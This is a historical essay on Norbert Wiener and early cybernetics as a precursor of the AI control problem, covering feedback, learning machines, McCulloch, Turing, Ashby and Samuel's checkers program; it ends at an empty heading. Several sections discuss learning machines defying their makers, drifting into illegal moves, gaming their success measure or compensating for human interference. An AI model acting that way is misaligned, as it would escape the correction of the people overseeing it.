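# Whether machines that learn can make decisions humans would not make: the control problem in early cybernetics

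## Cybernetics and what it meant by control, purpose and learning

The control problem is the question of how people can keep a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system acting as they want. The name is recent, but the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was raising a version of the question by the late 1940s, when electronic computers were only a few years old. Wiener held that a machine that learns from experience may make decisions its makers would not have made, and that governments, armies and companies can be machines in the same sense, with people as their parts. Both claims grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. They rely on ordinary words (purpose, machine, learning, control) to which cybernetics gave technical meanings that usually imply less than the everyday ones.

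Wiener took a doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he named the new field after the Greek word for "steersman", partly because ships' steering engines are among the oldest feedback devices. He became interested in feedback through the problem of shooting down aeroplanes.

### From aircraft to feedback

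By the start of the Second World War, bombers flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them. Gunners therefore had to aim at where the plane would be, and machinery had to calculate that position. Wiener worked on the calculation with Julian Bigelow, an engineer. Extending the plane's course in a straight line gives a fair first guess, since a plane that weaves spends longer in danger, but the pilot starts to weave once the first shell bursts. The weaving is still partly predictable because no pilot can move with complete freedom. Too sharp a turn causes a blackout and may break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and people under fire fall back on their training. Evasive flight therefore has patterns that can be described statistically. Wiener and Bigelow looked for the rule that a machine could apply to the plane's past track to forecast its position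 with the smallest average squared error.

The predictor never became a weapon. According to Wiener, the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight. Peter Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, writes that the predictor "never worked very well". But in working on it, Wiener and his collaborators had to describe people and machinery in the same mathematics, because one person flew the plane and another usually aimed the gun. They came to think that much voluntary human action depends on what engineers called feedback.

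In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for lay readers that he revised in 1954, Wiener (1950) defined feedback as the control of a machine by its actual performance instead of its expected performance. For example, feedback lets a lift's outer door open only when the lift has arrived. If the door opened because the lift had been ordered to that floor, it would sooner or later open on an empty shaft. A household thermostat also uses feedback, turning the heat up or down according to the room's actual temperature.

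The gunner's instruments specify the angle to which the gun barrel should swing. The barrel gets there quickly in warm weather, when its grease is thin, but lags in the cold, when the grease is stiff. So the engineer adds a sensor that measures the barrel's actual angle, a device that subtracts this from the specified angle, and a motor driven by the difference. The motor pushes hard when the difference is large and eases off as the barrel nears the specified angle.

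*Cybernetics* has the algebra, of which this is the simplest case. Call the ordered angle X and the remaining difference Y, and suppose the motor turns a difference Y into an angle A × Y. Then

Y = X − AY, so the barrel settles at AY = AX / (1 + A).

If A is 100 and the order is 60 degrees, the barrel settles at 59.4. If the grease stiffens in cold weather and halves the motor's effect, so that A is 50, the barrel still reaches 58.8. Without feedback, a drive adjusted to reach 60 degrees in summer would stop at 30 in winter. The feedback mechanism needs information only about the error, not about the grease.

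That calculation leaves out time, and feedback can go wrong over a series of corrections. If the barrel points 10 degrees short and each push moves it by half the remaining error, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and so on. If each push instead moves it by 2.2 times the error, the barrel swings 12 degrees past the mark, then 14.4 degrees short of it, then more than 17 past. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether the nervous system ever failed in this way. He answered at once that it did. Some patients with an injury to the cerebellum sit steadily until they reach for a glass of water, and then the hand swings in widening arcs until the water spills. This persuaded the three men that they had found something general, though one match between an equation and a disorder does not show that the brain works like a gun mount.

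### Purpose without a mind

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed classifying behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, whatever the object is made of. Behaviour counts as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has such a goal, but a clock has no purpose of its own, even though it serves somebody's, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. The paper argues that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that hold back any action that would otherwise overshoot it.

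This claim is too strong as stated, and the paper supplies its own counterexample. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, and the paper classifies such behaviour as purposeful but without feedback. It ends by reserving the word "teleological" for behaviour steered by feedback. It also acknowledges that "may be interpreted" is vague. These objections leave intact the modest part of the thesis, which is all the later argument about machines needs. An object can steer towards a goal, and make up for whatever gets in its way, without having a mind or wanting anything. The definition leaves open whether anybody wanted it to reach that particular goal.

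Wiener went far in generalising this picture, which had long been familiar to engineers. According to Andrew Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, generalising it as far as it would go was the field's founding move.

### What counts as a machine

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener defined a machine as "a device for converting incoming messages into outgoing messages", setting aside the common idea of a machine as a source of power. A message is any sequence of quantities that represent signals, such as electric currents or gauge readings. The machine's output at any moment depends on the messages it has received up to then.

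An office that takes in reports and sends out orders also satisfies this definition, whatever its clerks think or feel about the work. Wiener had already argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that giving an order to a machine is not essentially different from giving one to a person. He began with the control room of the Panama Canal locks, where indicators show whether a towing locomotive has stopped or has only received the order to stop, and then extended the point to "states, armies, and individual human beings". His example of an army without feedback came from the American War of Independence, when carelessness kept the orders for two British armies to meet at Saratoga from leaving England. No return message revealed the mistake, and General Burgoyne's force met disaster.

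The definition is broad enough to include a telephone line and perhaps a parrot, so calling an army a machine in this sense is not in itself alarming. Machines that also use some measure of success to guide their actions are more interesting, and those that learn are more interesting still.

### Correcting an action and changing a rule

The gun with feedback corrects itself by a fixed rule. However often the grease stiffens, the motor responds by that same rule. Wiener distinguished this from learning, in which the results of past performance change the general method of performing. Learning is still feedback, but "a feedback of policies and not of simple actions".

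Wiener used the anti-aircraft gun to show how a machine that learns differs from one that follows a fixed rule. The predictors of the day relied on fixed statistics about how planes of a given type fly, or let the gunner switch between a few sets of them. A gun that learned would record the flight of the plane in front of it, work out that plane's habits, and use them to revise its rule for aiming. It would have to aim quickly but could revise the rule slowly. As far as Wiener knew, nobody had yet built such a gun. He did find a simpler example already in use, a telephone system from the Dutch company Philips that recorded each subscriber's calls and gave quicker connections to the numbers that subscriber called most. This counted as learning under his definition, which did not require the machine to have any insight.

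*God and Golem* defines learning in general terms. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some principle, and the results are scored by some criterion of merit. The system learns if it adjusts its principle to raise the score. Wiener's chief example by then was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which revised its way of judging moves based on games won and lost. Such a player, Wiener wrote, "will continually transform itself into a different machine", and it may later follow rules that no programmer foresaw. Learning in this sense improves how the machine pursues a goal, but the criterion does not change, and somebody still has to supply the goal.

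### Lovelace and Butler

A century earlier, Ada Lovelace had given the classic reason for not worrying. In 1843 she published an English translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added her own *Notes by the Translator*. In the last of these, Note G (reprinted in the 2012 volume *Ada Lovelace*), she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

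Lovelace's remark is hard to dispute for a machine with fixed rules. The makers of a machine that learns know how to order it to revise its rules, but they may not know what it will do under the revised rules. Someone could therefore accept her remark in full and still not be reassured about such a machine.

Wiener associated the opposite fear, that machines would come to rule people, with the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. He thought it had been a metaphor in Butler, but that the automatic factory was turning it into an "immediate and non-metaphorical problem". At that point he was thinking mostly of wages. He argued that automatic machinery is a kind of slave labour, and that workers who must compete with slaves end up accepting the conditions of slaves. This could be called domination by machines, but it does not require a machine to give or disobey orders.

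### Two meanings of control

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener used the phrase "control problem" to mean the problem of aiming a gun. Asaro, too, uses it for the task of keeping the gun pointed at its target. Control in this engineering sense is regulation, which means using feedback to hold some quantity at or near a goal. In present-day writing on AI, control means people's ability to find out what a machine is doing, change its course and switch it off. Anyone who reads Wiener's phrase in this later sense will misread it.

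A machine can regulate its own behavior well without being under human control. A torpedo that homes accurately on a hospital ship is well regulated, even though it has the wrong target. Better regulation may even make a machine harder for people to control, because a machine that compensates for every disturbance will also compensate for their interference unless its designers prevent this.

The two senses share a root in Wiener's account of giving an order. He wrote that one person's control over another is effective only if the first attends to messages from the second that show whether the order was understood and obeyed. If the same is true of people and their machines, the control problem in the later sense concerns a feedback loop that includes human beings. It becomes a question of whether the machines' reports reach people, whether people can understand them, and whether their corrections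 arrive in time.

### Why Wiener wrote for the public

Soon after the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft corporation asked Wiener for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information is not always innocent, and that the scientists who built the bomb had ended up putting unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it. He did not expect his refusal to stop the company from getting the paper, since it belonged to the government and the company could ask for it there.

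Wiener admitted in *Cybernetics* that this left him in an awkward position. He believed the new techniques would come whatever he did, and that if scrupulous people withdrew, they would leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought he and his colleagues could at best keep their own work as far from war as possible and make sure that a large public understood what was coming. He had already talked to one or two senior American trade union officials, who were sympathetic but could do little. Wiener's letter to UAW President Walter Reuther (1949) was another appeal to a union leader, the head of the car workers' union, and stressed how great the social consequences of automatic machinery would be.

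In the same year the *New York Times* invited Wiener to say what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. Markoff (2013), in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*, reports that the Sunday editor disliked the first draft and Wiener wrote a second. The newspaper then asked him to resend the first so that it could combine the two. By then Wiener was in Mexico and the first draft was in his office at MIT, so he abandoned the piece. The second draft lay in the MIT archives until December 2012, when Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it.

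*The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) is largely about factories, and forecasts an industrial revolution "of unmitigated cruelty" if employers go on valuing people as they do. Towards the end, Wiener warned that a machine will carry out the request people actually make, even if they should have made a different one, and illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". Machines that learn also worried him because every degree of independence we give them is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He thought that only a humanity capable of awe would be capable of "controlling" such powers, a use of the word unrelated to aiming guns.

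## Two kinds of decision machine: one that obeys literally and one that learns

At the end of chapter X of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener returned to the two worries of his 1949 essay, literal obedience and defiance, by describing two machines that make decisions for people. He linked literal obedience to a machine that does not learn and defiance to one that does.

### The paw and the bottle

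The Monkey's Paw machine cannot learn. It is named after the Jacobs story in which a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener called any decision machine that cannot learn "completely literal-minded". He did not rule out using one, but he asked that people first examine the laws of its action and make sure it would act on principles they accept.

The djinnee machine learns and bases its decisions on what it has learned. It is named after the angry spirit that a fisherman frees from a sealed bottle in the *One Thousand and One Nights*. According to Wiener, this machine is "in no way" obliged to decide as we would have, or in a way we can accept. He offered no matching precaution here, only a warning that people who throw their responsibility onto a machine, whether or not it can learn, will find it coming back to them on the whirlwind.

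Wiener had led up to this by complaining that Americans had plenty of know-how, meaning skill in achieving a purpose, but very little "know-what", meaning the ability to settle what their purposes should be. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano and, within a week or two, clearly cared about the mechanism and hardly at all about the music. Wiener feared that people like this would accept a machine's decisions because it made them deftly, without asking about the principles behind them.

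The owner of a literal machine needs know-what mainly before giving the order, but with a learning machine the owner also needs it afterwards, because somebody has to notice if the machine's decisions stop serving the purpose.

### The argument in steps

Wiener's case against relying on the djinnee machine takes up only a few sentences. With his definition of learning filled in, it goes roughly like this:

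1. A machine that learns changes the rules by which it decides.
2. It changes them according to the results of its past decisions, and not according to what its makers would think of the new rules.
3. Nothing in this process guarantees that the new rules will lead to decisions the makers would have made, or even to decisions they would accept.
4. Anyone who hands a decision to such a machine is therefore accepting, in advance, whatever its experience has made of its rules.
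5. Handing the decision over is that person's own choice, so he or she remains responsible for what follows.

The first step is true by definition. Wiener's remarks on chess help with the next. He expected a learning chess machine's strength to depend on the people it had played. A wide variety of good opponents would probably make it a master, while badly chosen ones might more or less ruin it, as the wrong riders ruin a horse. So the makers influence the rules by choosing the opponents and deciding what counts as success, but they don't get to approve each change.

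Step 3 combines two separate claims. The machine's decisions may differ from the ones its makers would have made, and they may be unacceptable. The difference is often the reason for building the machine. A chess machine, for example, is meant to find moves its programmer would not have found. The second claim matters more, and it is true of learning in general but not of every machine that learns. The Philips telephone exchange could learn only whom to connect faster, so its makers had little reason to worry about what it might learn.

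Wiener asserted the last step more than he argued for it, but it is hard to deny. A doctor who tosses a coin to choose between two treatments is responsible for tossing it. But Wiener wrote as if one person built, owned and ran the machine, and he left open how responsibility is divided when these are different people.

The argument does not assume that the machine has malice or a will, though the spirit in the bottle has both. In the tale, the spirit spends his first centuries of captivity meaning to make his rescuer rich, but later resolves to kill whoever frees him. A machine whose policy changes with experience could change in a similar way, but Wiener did not draw this comparison. In a passage of the 1949 essay reprinted by the magazine Vice, he wrote that we have no reason to expect such genies to be "well disposed to us". Someone can lack goodwill towards us without bearing us ill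 will. The argument is consistent even with a machine that agrees with its makers every time, as long as nothing ensures that it will.

### Constraint and preference

Wiener described one way to limit what a learning machine may turn into. His example was a chess machine that would look two moves ahead and choose the line of play that led to the best-rated position. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had proposed a better way of rating positions, and wanted the machine to look further ahead when a piece was about to be captured. A machine that learned would also store on tape every game it had played and search them for anything relevant. In 1954 Wiener thought it was too early to design one, but that the time was probably not far off.

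The designer of such a machine can fix some features of its behaviour permanently, which Wiener called constraint, or give it only a statistical inclination towards some behaviour, which he called preference. He wrote that if a chess-playing machine can learn and the rules of chess are not among its constraints, it may change "without notice" into a machine doing a totally different task.

He did not explain how this could happen, but one possibility is that the machine prefers legal moves without being restricted to them. Suppose it makes an illegal move once in every hundred. Even before it learns anything, it will break the rules at least once in about a third of games in which it makes forty moves, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.33. If moving two pieces at once tends to win, learning will make such moves more frequent and other illegal moves worth trying. After enough games, the machine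 will be very good at a game that isn't chess. Nothing signals the change, because the machine drifts away from chess through the same kind of adjustment that would have improved its chess.

With the rules built in as constraints, the machine can still learn tactics and policies, but it will never make an illegal move. According to step 3, learning itself cannot provide this kind of guarantee. But the constraints guarantee only that moves are legal. The machine could still learn to drag out games it has already won if its measure of success happened to favour long ones.

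Chess is also an easy case, because its rules are complete and fit on a page or two. A designer can prevent a chess machine from moving a bishop like a rook, but has no comparable way to prevent a machine from making decisions that people will regret, because nobody has written down which decisions those are. Shannon had suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and picks the best move. Wiener took this seriously ("Let no man think that he is talking lightly"). War has no agreed list of legal moves to build into a machine, and a list of forbidden ones would be long and probably incomplete.

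### From "not obliged" to "dangerous"

A machine that is not obliged to decide acceptably may still do so, but there is no guarantee that it will. An employer has no guarantee that a new clerk will decide as the employer would have, either. This usually causes no trouble, because the clerk shares most of the employer's ideas about what is sensible, and the employer can start with small matters and see how things go. The missing guarantee becomes dangerous when the decisions have serious consequences and no similar safeguard exists.

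Wiener did not show in this chapter that learning machines are in that position. He filled part of the gap with his general view that the world is "a vast and largely hostile environment" where people achieve great things only at the risk of punishment, and where ignorance is punished as surely as arrogance. In such a world, a decision that nobody has vouched for is more likely to turn out badly. A reader with a more optimistic view could accept all five steps without being alarmed.

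I think a better bridge can be built from his advice about the literal machine.

The one safeguard Wiener had recommended was to examine a machine's rules beforehand. This works for a machine that obeys literally, because its rules stay fixed. People may still have to run the machine to see what it does, as they would with a chess program whose rules they know completely, but they know the principles it will act on. With a learning machine, the examination goes out of date as soon as the machine revises its rules, so it no longer works as a safeguard.

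One safeguard is to let the machine learn for a while, then stop the learning and examine the result. This turns a machine that learns (the djinnee) into one that obeys literally (the Monkey's Paw), and it helps as long as people can understand the rules the machine has learned. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener doubted that they could, arguing that programming a machine to learn leaves its designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions.

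Learning may also have an advantage. A literal machine that does harm will keep doing it until somebody stops it, but a machine that learns might take people's objections as part of its experience and change its behaviour.

### McCulloch's ethical robots

Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist and one of the founders of cybernetics, had developed a version of this idea two years before Wiener's revised edition. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, McCulloch (1952) asked what sort of machines could form a society in which their conduct "becomes self-disciplined". He said that questions of good and evil lie outside science. He used "ethical" to mean conduct that develops through dealings with others and serves the ends those dealings create. His model society had only two members, playing a game, and he left out larger groups because any two of three players can combine against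 the third.

McCulloch compared three machines that might play chess equally well. In the "naturally virtuous" machine, the builders connect the parts so that it can play only by the rules. In the "moral" machine, they write the rules into its program. The "ethical" machine starts with no rules. It has a desire to play and to win, and its opponents refuse to go on when it makes an illegal move.

The ethical machine moves almost at random at first. Failure disrupts its internal state, while success leaves it unchanged, a design McCulloch took from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. A memory records which conduct led to which result. The machine is built to seek games, and opponents quit when it makes an illegal move, so it learns to avoid such moves and eventually infers the rules with the same circuits that improve its play. McCulloch cited an estimate that it would need to store about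 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte. He added that even the desire to win need not be built in, because a beginner will learn what winning is if opponents also quit when it makes too many losing moves.

In Wiener's terms, the rules are constraints in the virtuous machine and at most learned preferences in the ethical one. The ethical machine that gave McCulloch hope is therefore much the same as the one that worried Wiener, a chess learner without the rules built in. Wiener pointed out that it might turn into a machine for some other task, which McCulloch counted as its great advantage because it could learn Go, checkers or whatever other game its society played.

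McCulloch's proposal weakens step 2 of the argument. People can bring human judgement into a machine's experience by refusing to play with it, which gives it a reason to behave as they require. But the machine learns the rules its opponents enforce, which may not be the rules they believe in. McCulloch recognised that if an opponent cheats consistently, the machine will learn that sort of cheating as part of the rules, something he thought "not unknown" among politicians.

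Careless opponents would cause similar trouble. Suppose the machine wins half its games when it plays legally. Suppose also that an illegal move wins the game if the opponent misses it, and that if the opponent notices, the game is abandoned and counts as a loss. The machine then wins more often by making illegal moves if the opponent misses more than half of them.

McCulloch held that even with honest and attentive opponents, the machine can infer the rules of chess only tentatively. It will conclude early on that nobody may move two pieces at once, and an opponent who castles will prove it wrong. However many games it plays, the next one may refute what it has inferred. He thought this put the ethical machine at a disadvantage compared with the other two.

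The scheme also depends on the opponent being able to stop playing. People who are affected by the game but are not playing have nothing to withhold, and McCulloch's two-member society does not include them. He imagined as many as a hundred of these machines calling one another up for games. The machines might well become sociable with each other, but that would give people outside the group little assurance.

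The paper also describes circular preferences, which make it harder to find out what a machine has come to value. McCulloch reported that a hundred male rats, deprived of food and sex, would all prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. He wrote that a nervous system of six cells could have such preferences. A machine with circular preferences would choose A over B and B over C, but C over A, so its owner could not reliably infer the third choice from the first two.

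### How Wiener's view hardened

Wiener's opinion of the danger fluctuated, and three years after the 1949 essay he was much more reassuring. Samuel (1981), in comments drafted for the editor of Wiener's collected works, quotes a 1952 paper called "The Future of Automatic Machinery". In it, Wiener argued that the machine is far less organised and complex than the human organism, and that its dangers are "not those of an independent will" but those of our own stupidities in material form. Samuel attributed this confidence to Wiener's belief in the "spatial inferiority" of computers, which needed far more room than a brain to do much less.

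The 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* has the same tone in places. Wiener wrote that the governing machine imagined by the Dominican friar Dubarle was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself, and that the real danger was that people would use such machines to control other people. He also advised readers not to take Samuel Butler's foresight too seriously. Yet the djinnee passage comes only a few pages later.

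Wiener's politics had softened too. Steve Heims, in his introduction to the 1989 reprint, compared the 1954 text with the 1950 original. In the original, Wiener presented the book as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". He ended it by attacking the Church, the Communist Party and American anti-communism, and blamed his country's condition on the worship of know-how over know-what. The revised edition is organised around statistical physics and leaves out most of the criticism of America. Wiener added that he had become less pessimistic because the business managers he had met at two large meetings seemed aware of the social dangers.

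By the end of the decade, Wiener was alarmed about the machines themselves. In a December 1959 lecture to American scientists, which became the 1960 article, he said that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and may be dangerous when they do. He rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people put into it, because checkers programs that learned were now beating their programmers and so were no longer under their "completely effective control". He now saw Butler's catastrophe, which he had played down in 1954, coming "nearer and nearer". In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon".

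The argument from the size of the machines was also failing. In a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that a machine that would once have had to be as big as the Empire State Building could now fit into a rather small room.

Samuel thought the 1952 paper level-headed and called the later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession". He was not a neutral judge, because he had written the checkers program, and Wiener's position had changed less than Samuel suggested. A program can be partly outside its maker's control without controlling anyone, so Wiener's 1960 statement does not contradict his 1954 one. The argument about the djinnee machine also stayed the same, but by 1960 a machine of that kind existed and played checkers well.

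One of Wiener's additions in 1960 went further. He compared the learning machine to a slave whose master wants him to be both intelligent and subservient. He thought that nobody can have both completely, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman owners. But a Greek slave had purposes of his own and good reason to resent his master's, and Wiener had made his 1954 argument without attributing anything like that to a machine.

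## Whether a machine can outplay its designer

When Wiener compared the machine to the clever Greek slave, he assumed that a machine can become better than its maker at its work. In the 1950s many people thought this impossible. A slave's intelligence does not come from his master, but everything in a machine seems to come from its designers and programmers, and it is hard to see how they could give it more skill than they have.

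### Turing's answer to Lovelace

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Like the physicist Douglas Hartree, he thought the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe the engine could learn. But the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can think for itself, a suitable program would have made the Analytical Engine do so too.

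Turing also answered two looser versions of the remark. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher. The other is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he hurriedly worked out what to expect and got it wrong. He expected critics to say that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine.

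Turing attributed the mistake to the assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but knowing the rules is not enough to find it. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

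A machine can easily surprise its designer without outplaying them. The Manchester program was hard to predict but wasn't better than Turing at anything, and a loose wire can also make a machine surprising. To outplay its designer, a machine has to choose differently from the designer and be right to do so.

Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever had just led up to it, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. He had tried this on one machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil can receive no more information than their number allows. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for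 every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to have another way to communicate, such as a simple language for giving orders.

### Ashby, Bigelow and the use of noise

Two years later the same question came up at one of the Macy conferences, the New York meetings where the founders of cybernetics discussed their ideas. Ashby, whose design for a self-correcting machine McCulloch had borrowed, argued that a chess machine could outplay its designer if it varied its play at random and kept only the variations that worked. He thought it could find strategies this way that no designer could have supplied. Julian Bigelow, Wiener's partner on the anti-aircraft predictor, objected that random noise adds no information. He thought the real question was whether the machine could gather statistics about the game faster than its maker could.

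Bigelow was right about noise. A table of random numbers would be the same whatever the rules of chess were, so it cannot favour good moves over bad ones. Ashby himself gave the best illustration of this in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 73 binary digits to write in a simple code. If we read each turn of a colliding air molecule, left or right, as a binary digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They spell out cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often. A child who doodled both equations would not be a mathematician. Ashby concluded that we wrongly admire geniuses for producing ideas, which is easy, when their skill lies in rejecting most of them.

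But the person who arranges for ideas to be thrown away need not know which one will survive. A designer who can tell a won game from a lost one can build a machine that keeps whatever wins. Ashby was right about this, and had argued it at length in a 1952 article on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers, the article's answer is that the true designer of such a machine is its human designer together with the environment that sends it information.

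The 1956 paper explains this by comparing intelligence with physical power. One stoker can keep all the wheels of a factory turning, because he uses a little energy to lift coal into the furnace and the coal supplies the rest. A medieval engineer could have argued that no machine can amplify a man's strength in this way, since none gives out more work than a man puts in. Ashby thought that selection could also work in two stages. Suppose a man decides which of two plumbers to telephone. His choice is worth one bit, the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. It leads his secretary to make a much larger selection, of 15.6 bits, when she finds the plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory.

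The example works only because somebody had already collected the numbers in a directory. Without it, the secretary would be guessing. So selection, like power, can grow by drawing on a supply outside the person who starts the process. A machine that learns draws on the results of its trials.

The information comes in slowly. A game that ends in a win or a loss provides at most one bit. Picking the one good strategy out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so it takes at least ten games, and ten are enough only if each game rules out half of the remaining candidates. A machine that tries one strategy after another will need about 512 trials on average. Nearly all of them fail, and because failure is expected, it provides little information. The first trial yields about a hundredth of a bit. Turing's sore child is in the same position. Noise provides none of the ten bits, but it helps generate the list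 of candidates, because a list drawn up by the designer would contain only strategies the designer had thought of.

Whether Ashby's method is practical therefore depends on the answer to Bigelow's question about speed. Ashby had a working example, the Homeostat, made of four boxes that acted on one another through feedback. Whenever any of its four needles could not settle at the centre, the Homeostat changed its own internal connections until all four did. It drew on about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, and he did not know in advance which would work. He also imagined a larger machine with a thousand components and a hundred possible settings for each. If it had to test every combination, at one a second, the search would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long, and a vastly faster machine would hardly help. If it could test each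 component separately, it would need only 100,000 trials and would finish in a little over a day.

So whether a machine can outplay its designer depends a good deal on whether it can work out which parts of its strategy contributed to a result. Knowing only that it lost does little to help a player identify which of its thirty-four moves were mistakes.

The exchange leaves out the fact that the rules of chess already determine the best move, so neither noise nor any number of practice games adds information about it in the strict sense. Practice works out the consequences of the rules, which is what Turing accused people of treating as worthless. By contrast, a gun that learns an enemy pilot's habits gains information its designer could not have calculated from any set of rules, however much time he had.

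### How Samuel's program chose a move

Arthur Samuel tested the question with a checkers program. He had a version running in 1952 and, by 1955, one that learned. He described the results in 1959. Samuel chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on the learning, but checkers is still much too large to play by searching every possibility. He estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move and would take 10²¹ centuries even at three billion choices a second.

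The program looked a few moves ahead instead. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. Early in the game it looked at least three moves ahead. It looked further when a capture was pending, because counting pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading, but never more than twenty moves ahead. A move usually took about thirty seconds.

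The program scored the position at the end of each line of play and then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of 5 and −3, while another allows replies that lead to 1 and 2. The program would get the 5 only if the opponent cooperated, so it would value the first move at −3 and the second at 1, and play the second.

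Samuel's program calculated the scores with a formula he called a scoring polynomial. For each of several features of the position, it took the difference between the two sides and multiplied it by a weight, then added up the results. Wiener called such a score a figure of merit and gave a simplified version with three features: the number of squares a player commands, the player's mobility and the number of pieces the player has. He imagined that their weights might be 9, 4 and 4, and that a machine might change them to 10, 3 and 2 after reviewing its past games.

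A choice between two moves can illustrate the effect of such a change. Move A leads to a position with 3 points for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces. Move B leads to one with 2 points for each.

| Weights | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 4 | 27 + 4 + 0 = 31 | 18 + 8 + 8 = 34 | B |
| 10, 3, 2 | 30 + 3 + 0 = 33 | 20 + 6 + 4 = 30 | A |

The position, the features and the formula are the same in both rows, yet the machine now makes the opposite choice. It prefers B whenever the weight for mobility plus twice the weight for pieces exceeds the weight for command. The programmer wrote the formula that sets this condition, but past games determined whether the weights met it. Wiener observed that a machine with fixed weights has a rigid chess personality, and a trick that has beaten it once will always beat it. If the weights change, the trick may stop working.

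There is also a limit here. Whatever weights the machine arrives at, it will never take account of a fourth feature.

### How the program learned

Samuel tried two methods. The simpler was rote learning, in which the program stored the positions it met, along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. This saved time and let the program look further ahead. If it searched three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score already reflected three further moves, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. It then stored the new score for the position it had started from, so later searches that reached that position could draw on all six moves.

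At first the program was slow to finish games it was winning. With two kings against one, nearly every position it could reach had a winning score, so the scores did not favour moves that made progress. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for every move between the present position and the one scored. The program then took the shortest route when it was winning and the longest when it was losing. With some 53,000 positions on tape, it played openings well and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving its middle game would take at least twenty times as many positions, and he rated the program as a better-than-average novice.

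The other method, which Samuel called generalisation, changed the program's weights instead of storing positions. He set up two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during play, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights for the next game. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark. Samuel took three black marks as a sign that Alpha's adjustments were not helping, so the program then set Alpha's heaviest weight to zero to force it to try something different.

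Samuel needed a way to tell whether a weight was wrong, but his only measure of a position was the scoring formula he was trying to improve. He got around this by using the fact that a poor formula does less damage when the program applies it further ahead. Alpha saved its score for a position and, a move later, compared it with the score it got by looking ahead from the new position. If the first was 5 and the second was 9, the original score had probably been too low, which suggested that the features counting in Alpha's favour deserved more weight and those counting against it less. Alpha kept a running record of how well each feature correlated with these corrections and set the weights accordingly.

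This eased the problem of credit. In the first series of tests, a game averaged 68 moves, about 20 of which led to changes in the formula. Alpha therefore made some 560 corrections over 28 games, while a program that learned only from final results would have made 28. Most of what Alpha learned also came from its own calculations rather than from anyone's judgment of its play.

Alpha could replace features as well as reweight them. Samuel had drawn up a list of 38 features, and the formula used 16 at a time. A feature that repeatedly ranked last went to the bottom of the reserve list. There are more than 22 billion ways to choose 16 features from 38, not counting the choice of weights. Samuel's list was, in Ashby's sense, a small selection that led to a much larger one.

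### The weight that Samuel kept fixed

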